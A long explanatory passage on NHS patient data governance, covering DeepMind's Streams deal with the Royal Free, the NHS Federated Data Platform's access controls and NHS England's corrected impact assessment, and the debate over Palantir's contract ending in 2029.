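Denham accepted that DeepMind was a processor, meaning that it had to follow the trust's instructions on how to use the data. That requirement protects patients only if a hospital gives narrow instructions and checks that the company follows them. The broad purposes in the 2015 agreement would have made this harder. In November 2016, DeepMind and the trust replaced the agreement with longer contracts that expressly restricted combining or disclosing the data.

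Some of Powles and Hodson's criticisms were specific to Google. They compared the public's position to being questioned through a one-way mirror, since Google knows a lot about people who can find out very little about it. They also feared that early access to NHS data would give DeepMind a lasting advantage over other companies, and that the NHS had not asked for enough in return. DeepMind said that IBM, Microsoft and others had supplied health services with similar technology for decades. Denham's ruling did not address this dispute because data protection law does not cover whether a company has become too powerful.

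Powles and Hodson nevertheless thought that emails or letters to patients would have prevented much of the trouble. They gave the example of Connecting Care, a project around Bristol that let health organisations share patient records. Its organisers wrote to everyone in the area to explain who was involved and how to opt out. Powles and Hodson also noted that DeepMind's later research deals, such as one with Moorfields Eye Hospital, avoided many of the same questions.

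DeepMind and the trust at first said that the article "completely misrepresents the reality" of how the NHS uses technology, according to Silicon UK's *Google's Deepmind NHS Data Deal Lambasted By Paper*. DeepMind was more apologetic after Denham's ruling. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Dominic King, who led its clinical work, admitted that the company should have publicised its work from the start and that the first agreement could have been much more detailed. They said they had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians rather than something patients and the public should help to shape, and had underestimated fears about a well-known technology company working in health.

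### The evidence that Streams helped patients

DeepMind and the trust defended the project partly by pointing to its benefits. After the launch, nurses reported that Streams saved them up to two hours a day, and the trust said it was helping clinicians provide faster care.

The review panel's first report describes a planned study of Streams as prospective, observational and limited to one hospital site. Researchers would follow patients as the hospital introduced the new system, without randomly assigning who was treated with it. This kind of study can show whether treatment speeds up or more patients recover after the launch, but it is less good at showing that the app was responsible, since hospitals often change staff or procedures at the same time.

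In June 2018, two years into the public argument, DeepMind was still waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation and described its evidence from nurses as anecdotal. The Royal Free asked patients to accept the transfer for the sake of better care, but they could not yet check how large the benefit was.

### The safeguards DeepMind added

DeepMind had announced its panel of nine independent reviewers in February 2016, together with Streams. The panel had a budget of £50,000 a year to spend on experts of its choice. Its members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked. DeepMind required only an annual report from the panel.

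Powles and Hodson doubted that a panel chosen by a company would seriously oppose it. By January 2017 the panel had published no minutes, and no member had publicly criticised the Royal Free project. But the panel's two annual reports were more independent than Powles and Hodson had expected. The panel said a company so close to Google should meet higher standards than others, and it hired a lawyer to examine DeepMind's use of data.

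DeepMind also started publishing its contracts with hospitals. Three other trusts, Imperial College Healthcare, Yeovil, and Taunton and Somerset, signed up for Streams despite the scandal. Another proposal, Verifiable Data Audit, would keep an unalterable log of how DeepMind's systems had processed the data, which outside auditors could eventually inspect. It was still in development in June 2018.

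That month the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether any of these commitments would last. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and both now belonged to the holding company Alphabet. The panel asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind's health team to break its promises, and whether a new chief executive could abandon them. The law would still apply, but much of what the panel valued went beyond what the law required. The panel recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments reliable even where they were not legally binding.

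The panel also questioned a statement on DeepMind's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". A separate DeepMind project on breast cancer screening was going to use Google's cloud service, which some people might think broke the promise. The panel thought Google's cloud was secure but wanted the company to say plainly what it meant.

### The move to Google

Five months later, in November 2018, the companies announced that Streams and its team would move from DeepMind to Google Health UK. The trust replaced its contracts in September 2019 to continue the work with the new organisation. It stopped using Streams to detect acute kidney injury about two months later, and had stopped using the app entirely by the end of January 2023.

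Alphabet owned both companies, so the move changed which organisation ran Streams but not its ultimate owner. The change affected some of DeepMind's promises more than others. Data protection law and the duty of confidence applied to the records whoever held them. The contracts were agreements between the hospital and its supplier, and the trust had a chance to negotiate when it replaced them. DeepMind had chosen to set up and pay for the independent panel, and hospitals and patients had no comparable say in whether a new organisation would keep it.

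DeepMind had also assured patients that it would never associate their records with Google accounts, products or services. Streams became a Google service once Google Health UK ran it. The promise then no longer held in the sense many patients had probably understood, even if Google kept the records completely separate from its other data.

Trust in a particular builder is therefore a weak basis for a long project. A patient might have accepted Streams because DeepMind was a British company with its own outside reviewers, but the patient had no say when Alphabet reorganised its businesses. A hospital that wants to rely on a builder's promises needs to put them in the contract and decide what happens if someone else takes over the project.

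### The patients' claim in court

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, tried to sue Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He first brought a claim under data protection law, but dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar case in 2021 that Richard Lloyd had brought against Google for about four million iPhone users. Prismall then claimed misuse of private information, arguing that the companies had obtained the records under an agreement that let them do more than build Streams, and had used them to develop their own capabilities for commercial gain.

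English law allows one person to sue for a whole group only if everyone in it has the "same interest" in the claim. Both sides agreed that this meant every one of the 1.6 million people needed a realistic chance of winning. The courts therefore had to imagine the weakest possible claimant, such as a patient who went to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned that it was only bruised, received a painkiller, and shared all of this on social media. That patient could not reasonably expect the same information to stay private, so the whole group's claim failed. The High Court struck it out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024.

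The judges did not rule that the transfer was lawful. They said that patients can normally expect information in their medical notes to stay private, and that individual patients might still bring successful claims if the deadline had not passed. Google had pointed out that Prismall had spoken to a newspaper about his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The judges called this argument "not an attractive one", given that Google had used patients' data for its own commercial purposes without their knowledge or consent.

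The Royal Free's patients therefore had no effective way to challenge the transfer as a group, which weakens the project's claim to legitimacy. Regulators had found fault with the trust but awarded patients no compensation, and an individual would have had to go to court over what might be a small sum. Sharp and colleagues thought that group claims of this kind would always be very difficult to bring. At the hearing, the court asked Prismall's barrister whether he wanted to continue with only the patients who had had X-rays or blood tests, whose claims the High Court's reasons did not seem to cover. He did not, and Google's barrister suggested that the case would not have been worth pursuing for so small a group.

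## How does the NHS Federated Data Platform protect patient data, and did the protection work as described?

NHS England wrote far more documentation for the FDP, whose contract began in March 2024, than the Royal Free did for Streams. It has published data protection impact assessments, privacy notices and processing instructions for the whole platform and for individual tools. In 2026 it admitted that one of the impact assessments contained a mistake.

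### One software package, many separate platforms

*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes the FDP as an overlay on NHS organisations' existing systems. Staff who schedule operations can use it to see in one place what a patient needs and which theatres are free, which might otherwise mean opening several systems.

Every instance runs the same software and uses the same data model, which NHS England calls an ontology. The model defines things such as a "patient" or an "encounter" so that every organisation describes them in the same way, but it contains no data. A tool that one hospital builds can therefore work in another, although neither hospital can see the other's records. According to NHS England's overarching DPIA, a trust must authorise any transfer of its data to another instance, and the recipient gets a copy.

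Trusts and care boards decide whether to use the FDP, which tools to adopt and what data to put in, but their choice isn't entirely free. NHS England paid for all the licences, sets the limits on how organisations may use the platform, and has asked every trust and care board to plan how to get the most out of it within two years, as Gloucestershire Hospitals (2025) told its patients.

The trust's web page also includes unfilled template text, which says that organisations "like (insert trust/ICB name)" are in full control of their own instance. The same page describes NHS England as the data controller "at all times", whereas under the overarching DPIA the trust controls its own patients' data. Gloucestershire may well have had the control it was supposed to have, but a patient relying on the page would have been wrong about who was responsible for their data.

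### The National Data Integration Tenant

Hospitals have a legal duty to send NHS England certain data. NHS England runs more than 400 national data collections, and it inherited over 25 ways of gathering them from the bodies that merged into it. It set up the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) to replace these methods with a single route, according to its *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025). A "tenant" is one customer's separate space on a shared software system.

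The NDIT is an instance of the FDP, separate from the national instance where analysts work. Much of the data that arrives in the NDIT is identifiable, because NHS England needs to know whose record it has before checking the record or matching it with others. In mid-2026 the NDIT held only a few datasets, including cancer waiting times and virtual wards, which care at home for patients who would otherwise be in hospital. But NHS England plans to move most of the data that now goes through an older national system into the NDIT, so the NDIT's access rules will eventually affect far more patients.

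### One cancer record, from hospital to dashboard

A hospital that treats a man for bowel cancer records the dates of his referral, diagnosis and first treatment, and its staff may manage his care with Cancer 360, one of the FDP's local tools. According to NHS England's *Cancer 360 FDP product privacy notice*, Palantir handles the data in that tool only on the trust's instructions. Oxford University Hospitals' *FDP Product Privacy Notice* states that staff share a patient's data only with other members of the care team, where the patient would reasonably expect it.

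The hospital then has to report how long he waited. It uploads his record to the outer part of the NDIT, where software checks the format and returns an error report if something is wrong. An automated process moves the record to a workspace for cancer waiting times in the inner part. Software there checks the record again, archives the original and matches the man against an index of patients drawn from the Personal Demographics Service, the NHS's national register of personal details. The index is updated daily and keeps old addresses, so a man who has moved house still counts as one person.

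Next, IQVIA's privacy software removes his name, NHS number, full address and full date of birth. The record then goes to the national instance, where NHS England uses it with thousands of others to produce a dashboard of waiting times. The table shows who could see the record at each stage, according to NHS England's corrected account.

| Stage | Can the patient be identified? | Who could see the record |
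|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own systems and local instance | Yes | The care team, and anyone else whose access the trust approves |
| Outer part of the NDIT | Yes | The hospital, for its own uploads only, and the NDIT's administrators |
| Inner part of the NDIT | Yes | Approved NHS England staff, three Palantir administrators, and other supplier engineers assigned to the dataset |
| IQVIA's privacy software | Until the software removes his details | No IQVIA staff |
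| National instance and dashboard | Not directly | Users whom NHS England authorises |

### What the safeguards do

NHS England gives Palantir written instructions for each tool. NHS England's *Form of Annex* (2025) contains those for the NDIT and lists the types of data the tool may process, from names and phone numbers to genetic data. The instructions prohibit storing or accessing the data outside the UK and name Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as subcontractors. When the work ends, Palantir must delete the data or let NHS England remove it, and IQVIA may not keep any data. These instructions are much narrower than the Royal Free's 2015 agreement with DeepMind.

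The instructions also give May 2025 as the NDIT's start date, but NHS England did not approve the DPIA until July. Some of this work was already under way, because the NDIT grew out of an existing instance. Even so, if the new system did start in May, NHS England was using it before it had finished assessing the risks.

Access depends on a person's job and the task. For example, a hospital might let a waiting-list manager open appointment data, but not use it for research. Users have to prove their identity in at least two ways when they log in. In the NDIT, each dataset has its own workspace, and NHS England has switched off downloads by default.

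The platform also logs what users do. Trusts can inspect the logs for their own instances, and a team at NHS England checks the NDIT's logs every month. If somebody checks carefully enough, the logs make it possible to catch an engineer who has looked up a neighbour's diagnosis, but they can't prevent the engineer from doing it.

NHS England bought the privacy software from IQVIA separately, so Palantir, which built the platform, does not also run the software that removes patients' identities. The software registers all personal data entering the FDP, which gives NHS England a record of what the platform holds. At launch it only registered data, and it was due to start removing identifiers later in 2024. The separation protects patients less in the NDIT than in the national instance, because a cancer record is already on Palantir's platform before it reaches IQVIA's software.

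Under other contract terms, Palantir does not own NHS data and may not use it for its own purposes, according to Gloucestershire Hospitals. The contract also requires open standards and entitles NHS England to get its data out when it leaves. These terms would make it easier for the NHS to change supplier, but they do little to limit what an engineer can see in the meantime.

### Why the man cannot opt out

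If the man with bowel cancer has registered a national data opt-out, his record will still reach the dashboard. NHS England has a different reason for this at each stage. The hospital uses his data for his own care. NHS England then collects the record from the hospital into the NDIT under a legal direction, which the opt-out does not override, according to NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product privacy notice*. The software removes the details that identify him before the record reaches the dashboard. The opt-out could still apply if NHS England later sent his data out of the NDIT for another purpose, such as research. NHS England would have to decide that in a separate assessment.

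Public explanations have usually given only the first reason. Gloucestershire Hospitals told patients that the FDP processed identifiable data only for individual care, which is hard to reconcile with collecting named cancer records to monitor waiting times nationally. In a statement on 3 June 2026, the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, also wrote that the platform was "currently used solely to support care delivery". She removed the passage the following month, saying it was outside the scope of her statement and might have caused confusion. The opt-out gives patients little choice when even the Guardian finds it difficult to explain.

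### The mistake about who had access

NHS England approved the NDIT's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in July 2025 and published it on 9 January 2026 (*NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment*, 2026). NHS England wrote twice that "Only NHSE Staff with genuine need" could enter the area holding identifiable data, and once that the NDIT was "only accessible by approved staff within NHS England". It called the separation of the two areas "a strong mitigation" against people getting access they should not have, and rated the remaining risk as low.

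Most readers would have believed the explicit statements about staff, because a company's software can process data without its employees seeing any of it. A careful reader might still have had doubts, because NHS England named Palantir in the same document as a processor of personal data in the NDIT, and its table of risks relied on contracts with "external suppliers" to prevent misuse. The privacy notice, last updated on the day NHS England published the DPIA, was misleading too. It told patients that Palantir processed de-identified data, and that NHS England de-identified their records before transferring them into the FDP. But identifiable records were going into the NDIT, which is part of the FDP.

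In May 2026 Digital Health reported that the NHS was giving staff from Palantir and other companies "unlimited access" to identifiable patient data. Digital Health later reported a reply from Louis Mosley, executive vice chair of Palantir UK, who said the phrase came from a technical design document and described a permission inside the NDIT, not access to all NHS patient data. His reply made the original report less alarming but did not explain why the DPIA mentioned only NHS England staff.

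An MP then asked whether the government had updated the FDP's assessment to reflect wider access for people outside the NHS. According to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), the health minister Preet Kaur Gill answered on 28 May that the DPIAs, including the NDIT's, reflected the platform's design and operation. Six days later Byrne published her statement. Her office and the Information Commissioner's Office had both reviewed the DPIA, but she had learned of the suppliers' access only from press reports, which the FDP team then confirmed. Many members of the public had written to her through a campaign against Palantir's role.

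### NHS England's correction

In its reply, NHS England said that three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the NDIT. They provide round-the-clock support, including managing settings and security across the whole NDIT. As of 15 June 2026, another 33 engineers from several suppliers had more limited access to particular projects. Some were building the tool that hospitals will use to submit data about virtual wards. NHS England did not say how many of the 33 worked for Palantir.

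The engineers could see identifiable data when a technical task required it, but NHS England said this was not routine. They all needed government security clearance, and NHS England had to reconfirm each outside administrator's access every three months.

NHS England apologised for "any confusion". It said it had updated the privacy notice, was correcting the DPIA, and was improving how it tells others about changes. It also began reviewing suppliers' permissions to reduce them "wherever it is safe and practical to do so", which suggests that some of the access might not have been necessary.

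NHS England said in its defence that its website had always made clear that authorised supplier staff would get access for approved purposes. This is partly true, since the overarching DPIA mentions access for technical support. But a patient who looked up the NDIT would have found a specific DPIA and privacy notice that both gave the opposite impression.

The title of Stan's *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (2026) implies that NHS England deliberately concealed the access. NHS England admitted only to an error, which fits the evidence better, because an organisation trying to hide Palantir's involvement would probably not have named the company as a processor in the same document.

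In an updated statement on 28 July, Byrne reported NHS England's view that the access was technically necessary, but said her office could not verify this independently (National Data Guardian, 2026). She thought the case had shown how quickly confidence erodes when people are surprised by who can see their data. She still strongly supported the platform's aims, and argued that NHS England should treat any data programme as a "trust project" first. In October she wrote to the Minister for Health Innovation about trust in the platform (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026).

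### Did the control fail, or the description of it?

Neither NHS England, Byrne nor the press coverage of the correction reported that any engineer had misused patient data. The engineers had permission to use the NDIT, and their access was time-limited and logged. On this evidence, the mistake was mainly in how the protections were described. The evidence is limited, though, because NHS England checks the logs itself and Byrne has no power to investigate.

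When NHS England judged the risk of improper access to be low, one of the safeguards it counted was restricting access to its own staff, but it wasn't applying that restriction. None of the 15 risks it listed dealt specifically with suppliers' engineers seeing identifiable records. The risk might still have been low with the engineers included, given their security clearance and the audits, but NHS England had not published an assessment of that arrangement.

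Some other controls were unfinished when NHS England approved the DPIA. One senior official was approving every access request until NHS England wrote a permanent procedure. It also gave itself until November 2025 to set out how it would review people's access and remove it when they changed jobs.

The mistake also weakened outside scrutiny. Byrne's office commented on a draft of the DPIA in April 2025, and NHS England dealt with the Information Commissioner's comments the following month. If Byrne's office and the Commissioner had known about the engineers, they could have asked whether Palantir needed administrative access, or whether NHS staff could do some of the work. NHS England started asking similar questions only after the press reports, more than a year later.

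NHS England has not said when the engineers first got access. In June 2026 Byrne asked it to consult her promptly when significant decisions change, which suggests she thought the arrangements might have changed after her review. If they did, NHS England failed to tell her. If the engineers had access all along, her office reviewed a false description of the NDIT.

The consequences were less serious than when HSCIC failed to apply patients' type 2 objections. The engineers in the NDIT were working under contract for the NHS, and NHS England has reported no sign that data went anywhere it shouldn't have. But in both cases an NHS body described a protection it was not providing.

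NHS England wrote the DPIA, so Palantir was not responsible for the mistake. The same error about another company's engineers would have misled patients just as much, though it might have attracted less attention. Byrne thought the strong feelings reflected both how much people care about confidentiality and some people's continuing concern about Palantir's role in the NHS.

Powell's briefing to MPs at the end of October 2026 still gave the simpler account of the platform, despite the correction. Drawing on NHS England's explanation of the FDP, it said that identifying information is removed when local organisations share data nationally. That is true of the national dashboard, but the briefing leaves out the NDIT, where the names arrive first.

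## How did the choice of Palantir affect the platform?

Byrne thought some of the strong feeling about the engineers' access came from concern about Palantir itself. The company sells software that combines data from many separate systems. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp founded it with early backing from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, and Karp is still its chief executive. It designed one of its main products, Gotham, for intelligence agencies and armed forces, and sells another, Foundry, to businesses and public bodies. *Deep Dive*, by The Bear (2026), a blogger who worked with Foundry in the NHS, lists Palantir customers including the US military, US immigration enforcement, the UK's Ministry of Defence, police forces and banks.

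Critics also object to Thiel's politics. In 2009 he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. In January 2023, when Palantir was trying to win an NHS data contract, he told the Oxford Union that British people's attachment to the NHS was a case of "Stockholm syndrome", and he wanted the service opened to market forces. The company said these were his personal views. But it became harder to treat its leaders' opinions as private in April 2026, when the company used its own X account to publish a summary of a book in which Karp and his co-author call on Silicon Valley to help build AI weapons.

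Palantir had already been working for the NHS since 2020, when it won deals for the Covid-19 Datastore during the pandemic. The campaign group Foxglove challenged those deals, which it called secret, and still counts them as the start of its campaign, according to Hegarty (2026) in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

### The contract

The FDP contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years and covers up to 240 NHS organisations, but NHS England committed to only the first three years, from March 2024. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026) that NHS England could then extend the contract by two years, then one year, then one more. The first chance to leave, which critics call the break clause, therefore came in early 2027. Powell reports that NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it wanted to leave then.

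NHS England judged bidders on financial stability, commercial compliance, technical capability, information governance, data security and social value. Any supplier could bid, and ministers have stressed that several assessors made the choice and considered value for money. None of the criteria directly covered whether patients and staff would accept the supplier. Good Law Project, one of the groups that campaigned to end the deal, reports in *WIN* (2026) that the health department then published the contract with most of its pages blanked out, and released more only after legal action.

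### Which objections are about Palantir

Critics of the contract often make several objections at once. Most of them would survive a change of supplier.

| Objection | Which other suppliers would it apply to? |
|---|---|
| Palantir's other customers and its founders' views | Only those with similar customers or leaders |
| Foreign control of NHS systems | Any foreign company, including Amazon, which hosts the platform |
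| Vendor lock-in | Any company that supplies the whole platform, including a British one |
| Secrecy in the procurement | Any company chosen in the same way |
| Weak evidence of benefit | Any company whose results NHS England measured in the same way |

The first objection concerns Palantir's work for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement. According to Stanciuc's *44,000 object to Palantir’s NHS data platform, the Guardian reports* (2026), Palantir executive Louis Mosley has said that the company's technology helped to locate hostages in Gaza and was not used for military targeting. A coalition of eight groups, including Amnesty International UK and the Doctors' Association UK, wants the NHS to exclude any company involved in grave human rights abuses. In its statement, Just Treatment's *FDP contract will end, but government refuses to kick Palantir out* (2026), the coalition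 argues that one country's health system "cannot be built on another's destruction". Access controls and audit logs don't address this objection, because it would apply even if Palantir handled every NHS record perfectly.

Some people have a more practical fear, that patient data could help the authorities find migrants. According to the minutes in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), officials told an advisory group that the FDP's tools do not process immigration or residency status. The NHS had traced patients for the UK Border Agency years before Palantir arrived, so this risk depends on government policy at least as much as on the builder.

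Concern about foreign control also goes beyond Palantir. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP in London, worries about the NHS's growing reliance on foreign technologies that UK law can barely reach. Palantir and NHS England reply that the data stays in the UK and under NHS control. But storing the records in the UK doesn't exempt an American supplier from American law.

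In response to concerns about lock-in, ministers point to the contract's open standards and the platform's shared data model. Both should help the NHS move its data elsewhere, but they would do less to help it replace the tools hospitals have built on Foundry or retrain the staff who have learned to use it. Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* argues more broadly that relying on a few suppliers weakens the government's bargaining power over price, disadvantages competitors and gives attackers a single target.

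The complaints about procurement are mostly about the government. *Palantir and the NHS* (2026), a UK Parliament motion tabled in February 2026 and signed by 60 MPs, condemns the lack of transparency around the award. It also mentions reports that Lord Mandelson had helped Palantir to win government contracts, and asks ministers to publish their correspondence with him and the company. Ministers have said that the tender was open and competitive, but the public may still not have seen enough of it to judge.

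### What the NHS's own data officers wanted

In February 2025 Marc Farr, chair of a network of NHS chief data and analytical officers, wrote on their behalf to ask NHS England to treat the need for the platform and the choice of supplier as separate matters (Farr, 2025, *Letter from Chief Data and Analytical Officers' Network (CDAON) to NHS England*).

Farr said the network fully supported the aim of connecting national health datasets and making them available outside any company's own system, which he called "absolutely essential". But he thought the programme had drifted from connecting data towards persuading the NHS to adopt particular tools on one company's software. Many local organisations already had tools that did more. A platform for NHS data also couldn't meet every local need, since people's health depends on other services too. NHS England had spent almost all the money on technology,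 although getting staff to adopt a system often costs more. Organisations with strained budgets would have to meet those costs without an independent evaluation of whether the platform was worth it.

All of this would also be true of a platform from a British company or an in-house team. Farr was more guarded about Palantir. He wrote that data officers had no say over the supplier, that NHS England had missed an opportunity by not involving them more in the procurement, and that it was for NHS England to answer the public's concerns. But people regularly asked his members about their dealings with the FDP and its suppliers. He wrote that they had to respond to these concerns to protect trust, which was "hard won and easily lost". Local data teams therefore had to deal with some of the consequences of a decision they hadn't made.

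He also worried that the NHS might come to rely on Palantir's own AI tools, which local analysts might not be able to inspect. In May 2026 a group called NHS Analysts Together went further and launched an open letter against the platform. The group explained the letter in openDemocracy's *We’re NHS analysts organising together against Palantir. Here’s why* (2026).

### How much the uptake figures prove

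By February 2026, 168 trusts had signed up to the FDP and 123 were live, which is substantial for a project that critics describe as widely rejected. Ministers were aiming to support adoption in 85% of trusts by the end of March, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026), and had said the previous autumn that the programme was ahead of plan.

Signing up for the platform doesn't show that a hospital freely chose Palantir. Farr had told NHS England that it did "not equate to full endorsement". In January 2026 Zubir Ahmed, a health minister, said that the government had not formally made the platform compulsory (Parallel Parliament, *NHS England*, 2026). But under NHS planning rules, every trust and care board is expected to join and start using its core products by 2028/29. A trust that joined early may have been enthusiastic, or it may have wanted to get a requirement out of the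 way.

Trusts that sign up also don't necessarily use the platform. Good Law Project says freedom of information requests showed that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from it had not used it. If so, the official figures exaggerate the platform's reach.

Marsden (2026), in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*, describes widespread reluctance in hospitals and reports that officials had warned that Palantir's political reputation would affect uptake. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of builder mattered in practice. It is hard to say how much, because hospitals also had the ordinary reasons for reluctance that Farr gave, such as tools they already preferred.

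### The argument over benefits

In April 2026 Ahmed told MPs that the programme had beaten every target since its launch. In a debate that month, the minister cited independent estimates that the FDP was saving up to £2.4 billion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th April 2026* (2026). Palantir later said that trusts using its software had recorded 117,000 additional operations and a 14.3% cut in discharge delays for long-stay patients.

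Many of NHS England's figures come from comparing a hospital's performance before and after it adopted a tool. Suppose a hospital did 1,000 operations a month before and 1,050 afterwards. The tool might have freed up theatre time, but the hospital might also have hired surgeons or reopened a ward. On 6 June 2026 NHS England added a sentence to its methods page saying it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect because it had not controlled for other variables.

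After members of the public and journalists complained, the Office for Statistics Regulation looked into the change. NHS England told the regulator that the old page had already described before-and-after comparisons and had never claimed to prove causation. The regulator welcomed the new sentence but understood why many readers had seen it as a significant change. NHS England agreed to put the warning on the main benefits page, label before-and-after comparisons clearly in public statements, and publish results for individual trusts. The regulator was satisfied that NHS England's statisticians were independent, but wanted them to have more influence over what press offices and ministers said.

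Some of the critics' evidence has the same weakness. Foxglove also relied on a before-and-after comparison when it found that a third of the trusts using the FDP's tools were doing fewer operations than before.

The dispute over Optica, a tool that helps hospitals plan discharges, is more informative because both sides had a comparison group. The Health Foundation, a charity, found "no noticeable improvement" in discharge performance. NHS England disagreed in an internal report, which Koopman (2026) describes in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'*. The report found that, among long-stay patients, days lost to delayed discharge fell by 14.1% to 14.9% at trusts with Optica and rose by 2.9% to 3.5% at trusts without it. NHS England argued that the Health Foundation had included many short stays, which Optica is not mainly designed to address.

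That is a reasonable objection, and a gap of about 17 percentage points is large. But NHS England has not published the report, and the trusts that adopted Optica may have been better run or already working harder on discharges. NHS England's higher figure, a 28% fall among patients whom staff managed directly through Optica, is even weaker evidence because staff may have picked patients who were easier to send home.

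NHS England has commissioned Imperial College London to evaluate the platform independently, starting with Optica and the tool for inpatients, and plans to invite the Health Foundation's analysts to contribute. The final report is due in 2029, so ministers had to decide on the contract without it.

### The calls to end the contract

On 3 June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use the break clause and either build a replacement itself or find a British supplier. The committee's main reason, given in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), was dependence on a few American companies, which could leave digital public services "at the mercy" of foreign actors. It called Palantir the most worrying example, but also named Microsoft and Amazon Web Services in its full report, *Rewiring the state* (2026).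 Within a week the government was reviewing the contract (Constantin, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, 2026).

The Health and Social Care Committee followed on 9 July with a letter to the health minister, Preet Kaur Gill. By then NHS England had admitted its mistake about who could see identifiable data. Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* quotes the committee's chair, Layla Moran, who wanted a replacement ready by spring 2027 "in the interest of public confidence in the NHS". She accepted that the FDP might have had some advantages, but said it was not the only option. Her committee's case relied much more on trust than the first committee's, so it is closer to the view that who builds a project determines whether the public accepts it.

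James Frith, by then the minister for health innovation, accepted part of that case in his August letter on mistrust of Palantir, which the health committee published on 2 September. Until then, NHS England had mostly answered the critics by describing its safeguards.

At the end of September more than 44,000 people filed legal objections through the campaign group 38 Degrees. They used article 21 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, which requires an organisation to stop using a person's data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds. The objections targeted the FDP itself, unlike the national data opt-out. The objectors argued that Palantir's involvement undermined trust in the confidentiality of NHS data. NHS England said it would respond under data protection law. Stanciuc also reports a claim by the health charity Medact that more than 85,000 patients had complained to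 their hospitals.

Campaigners organised both efforts, so neither measures what the public thinks. The 44,000 objectors are fewer than one in a thousand people in England, but objecting formally took effort, and many more people may dislike the contract without having done so.

The government formally replied in October to the first committee, now called the Science and Technology Committee. According to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers agreed to write a strategy for ending vendor lock-in, but neither promised nor refused to use the break clause.

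### The November 2026 decision

In early November the Financial Times reported that a review by ministers had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months and too disruptive to remove it. Hegarty (2026) replied in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that this was the wrong test. If NHS England ended the contract, Palantir would have to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months, so ministers did not need a replacement ready on the day the first term ended. This is a strong reply to the four-month argument but a weaker one to the worry about disruption, because hospitals would still have to change systems on an unplanned timetable.

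On 16 November Frith told the Commons that the contract would run until March 2029, two years beyond its first term. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*). Formal procurement will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. The new contract will emphasise open standards and leave more room for British technology, although foreign companies can bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

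Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Good Law Project announced a win, while the wider coalition praised the end date but said ministers should have used the break clause. They could all find something to like because the decision uses the first extension that the original contract allowed, but Frith gave up the option of keeping Palantir for the final two years, until 2031.

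An 18-month procurement that starts after September 2027 will finish after the contract ends, and the winning supplier will then need time to move hospitals across. If the clause about continuing support works as Hegarty describes, Palantir could still be helping to run parts of the service until 2031.

### What the distrust changed

Campaigners credit themselves with the end date, and Hegarty says that without them ministers would have approved the extension months earlier. The campaigners probably did make a quiet renewal impossible. But Frith's public reason for the new tender was to avoid "over-dependence" on one supplier, which would be a reason to replace any dominant company. The first committee had made that argument without relying on Gaza or Thiel. We can't tell whether ministers would have set the same date for an equally dominant supplier that nobody disliked.

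The effect on scrutiny is easier to trace. Distrust of Palantir made the project's sponsor more accountable. Legal action exposed more of the contract. NHS England told the statistics regulator that it had expanded its methods page partly because of the many freedom of information requests. Patients who wrote to the National Data Guardian about Palantir gave her another reason to ask who could see their records. A less controversial builder with equally weak evidence and equally wide access might have faced fewer questions.

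The choice of Palantir had much less effect on the platform itself. The decision did not change the data, the legal powers or patients' lack of an opt-out, and Palantir will run the software until at least 2029. Opponents of care.data persuaded NHS England to stop before the national collection began, but opposition to the FDP peaked after hospitals had started using it. By then, the cost of removing the platform had become the government's main argument for keeping it.

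The contract's end date also gives hospitals a new reason to hesitate, because even a trust with no opinion about Palantir may not want to build tools on Foundry that it might have to rebuild for another company. The coalition has asked trusts not to start or expand their use of the platform while Palantir runs it, but trusts are still expected under the planning rules to use its core products by 2028/29, the financial year in which the contract ends.

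## When people choose between data-sharing schemes, does the organisation or the safeguard count for more?

An ordinary poll can measure how many people are unhappy with a project like the FDP, but it is less good at finding out whether the supplier, the missing opt-out or something else bothers them most. Researchers separate these reasons with conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented schemes whose features vary at random. A distrusted company is sometimes paired with excellent safeguards, and a hospital sometimes with none.

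### How a conjoint experiment works

The researchers choose some features, such as who receives the data, and write several options for each. A computer combines the options into schemes. People then choose between two schemes or rate schemes one at a time.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, ran an experiment in 2021 as part of its *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey*. In it, 4,257 people each saw six pairs of schemes and picked the one in each pair for which they would be more willing to share their data. For example, one scheme might have the NHS using people's age and gender, averaged across the population, to improve government policy under strict rules, while the other had a bank using location data that identified people to create new products, with no rules.

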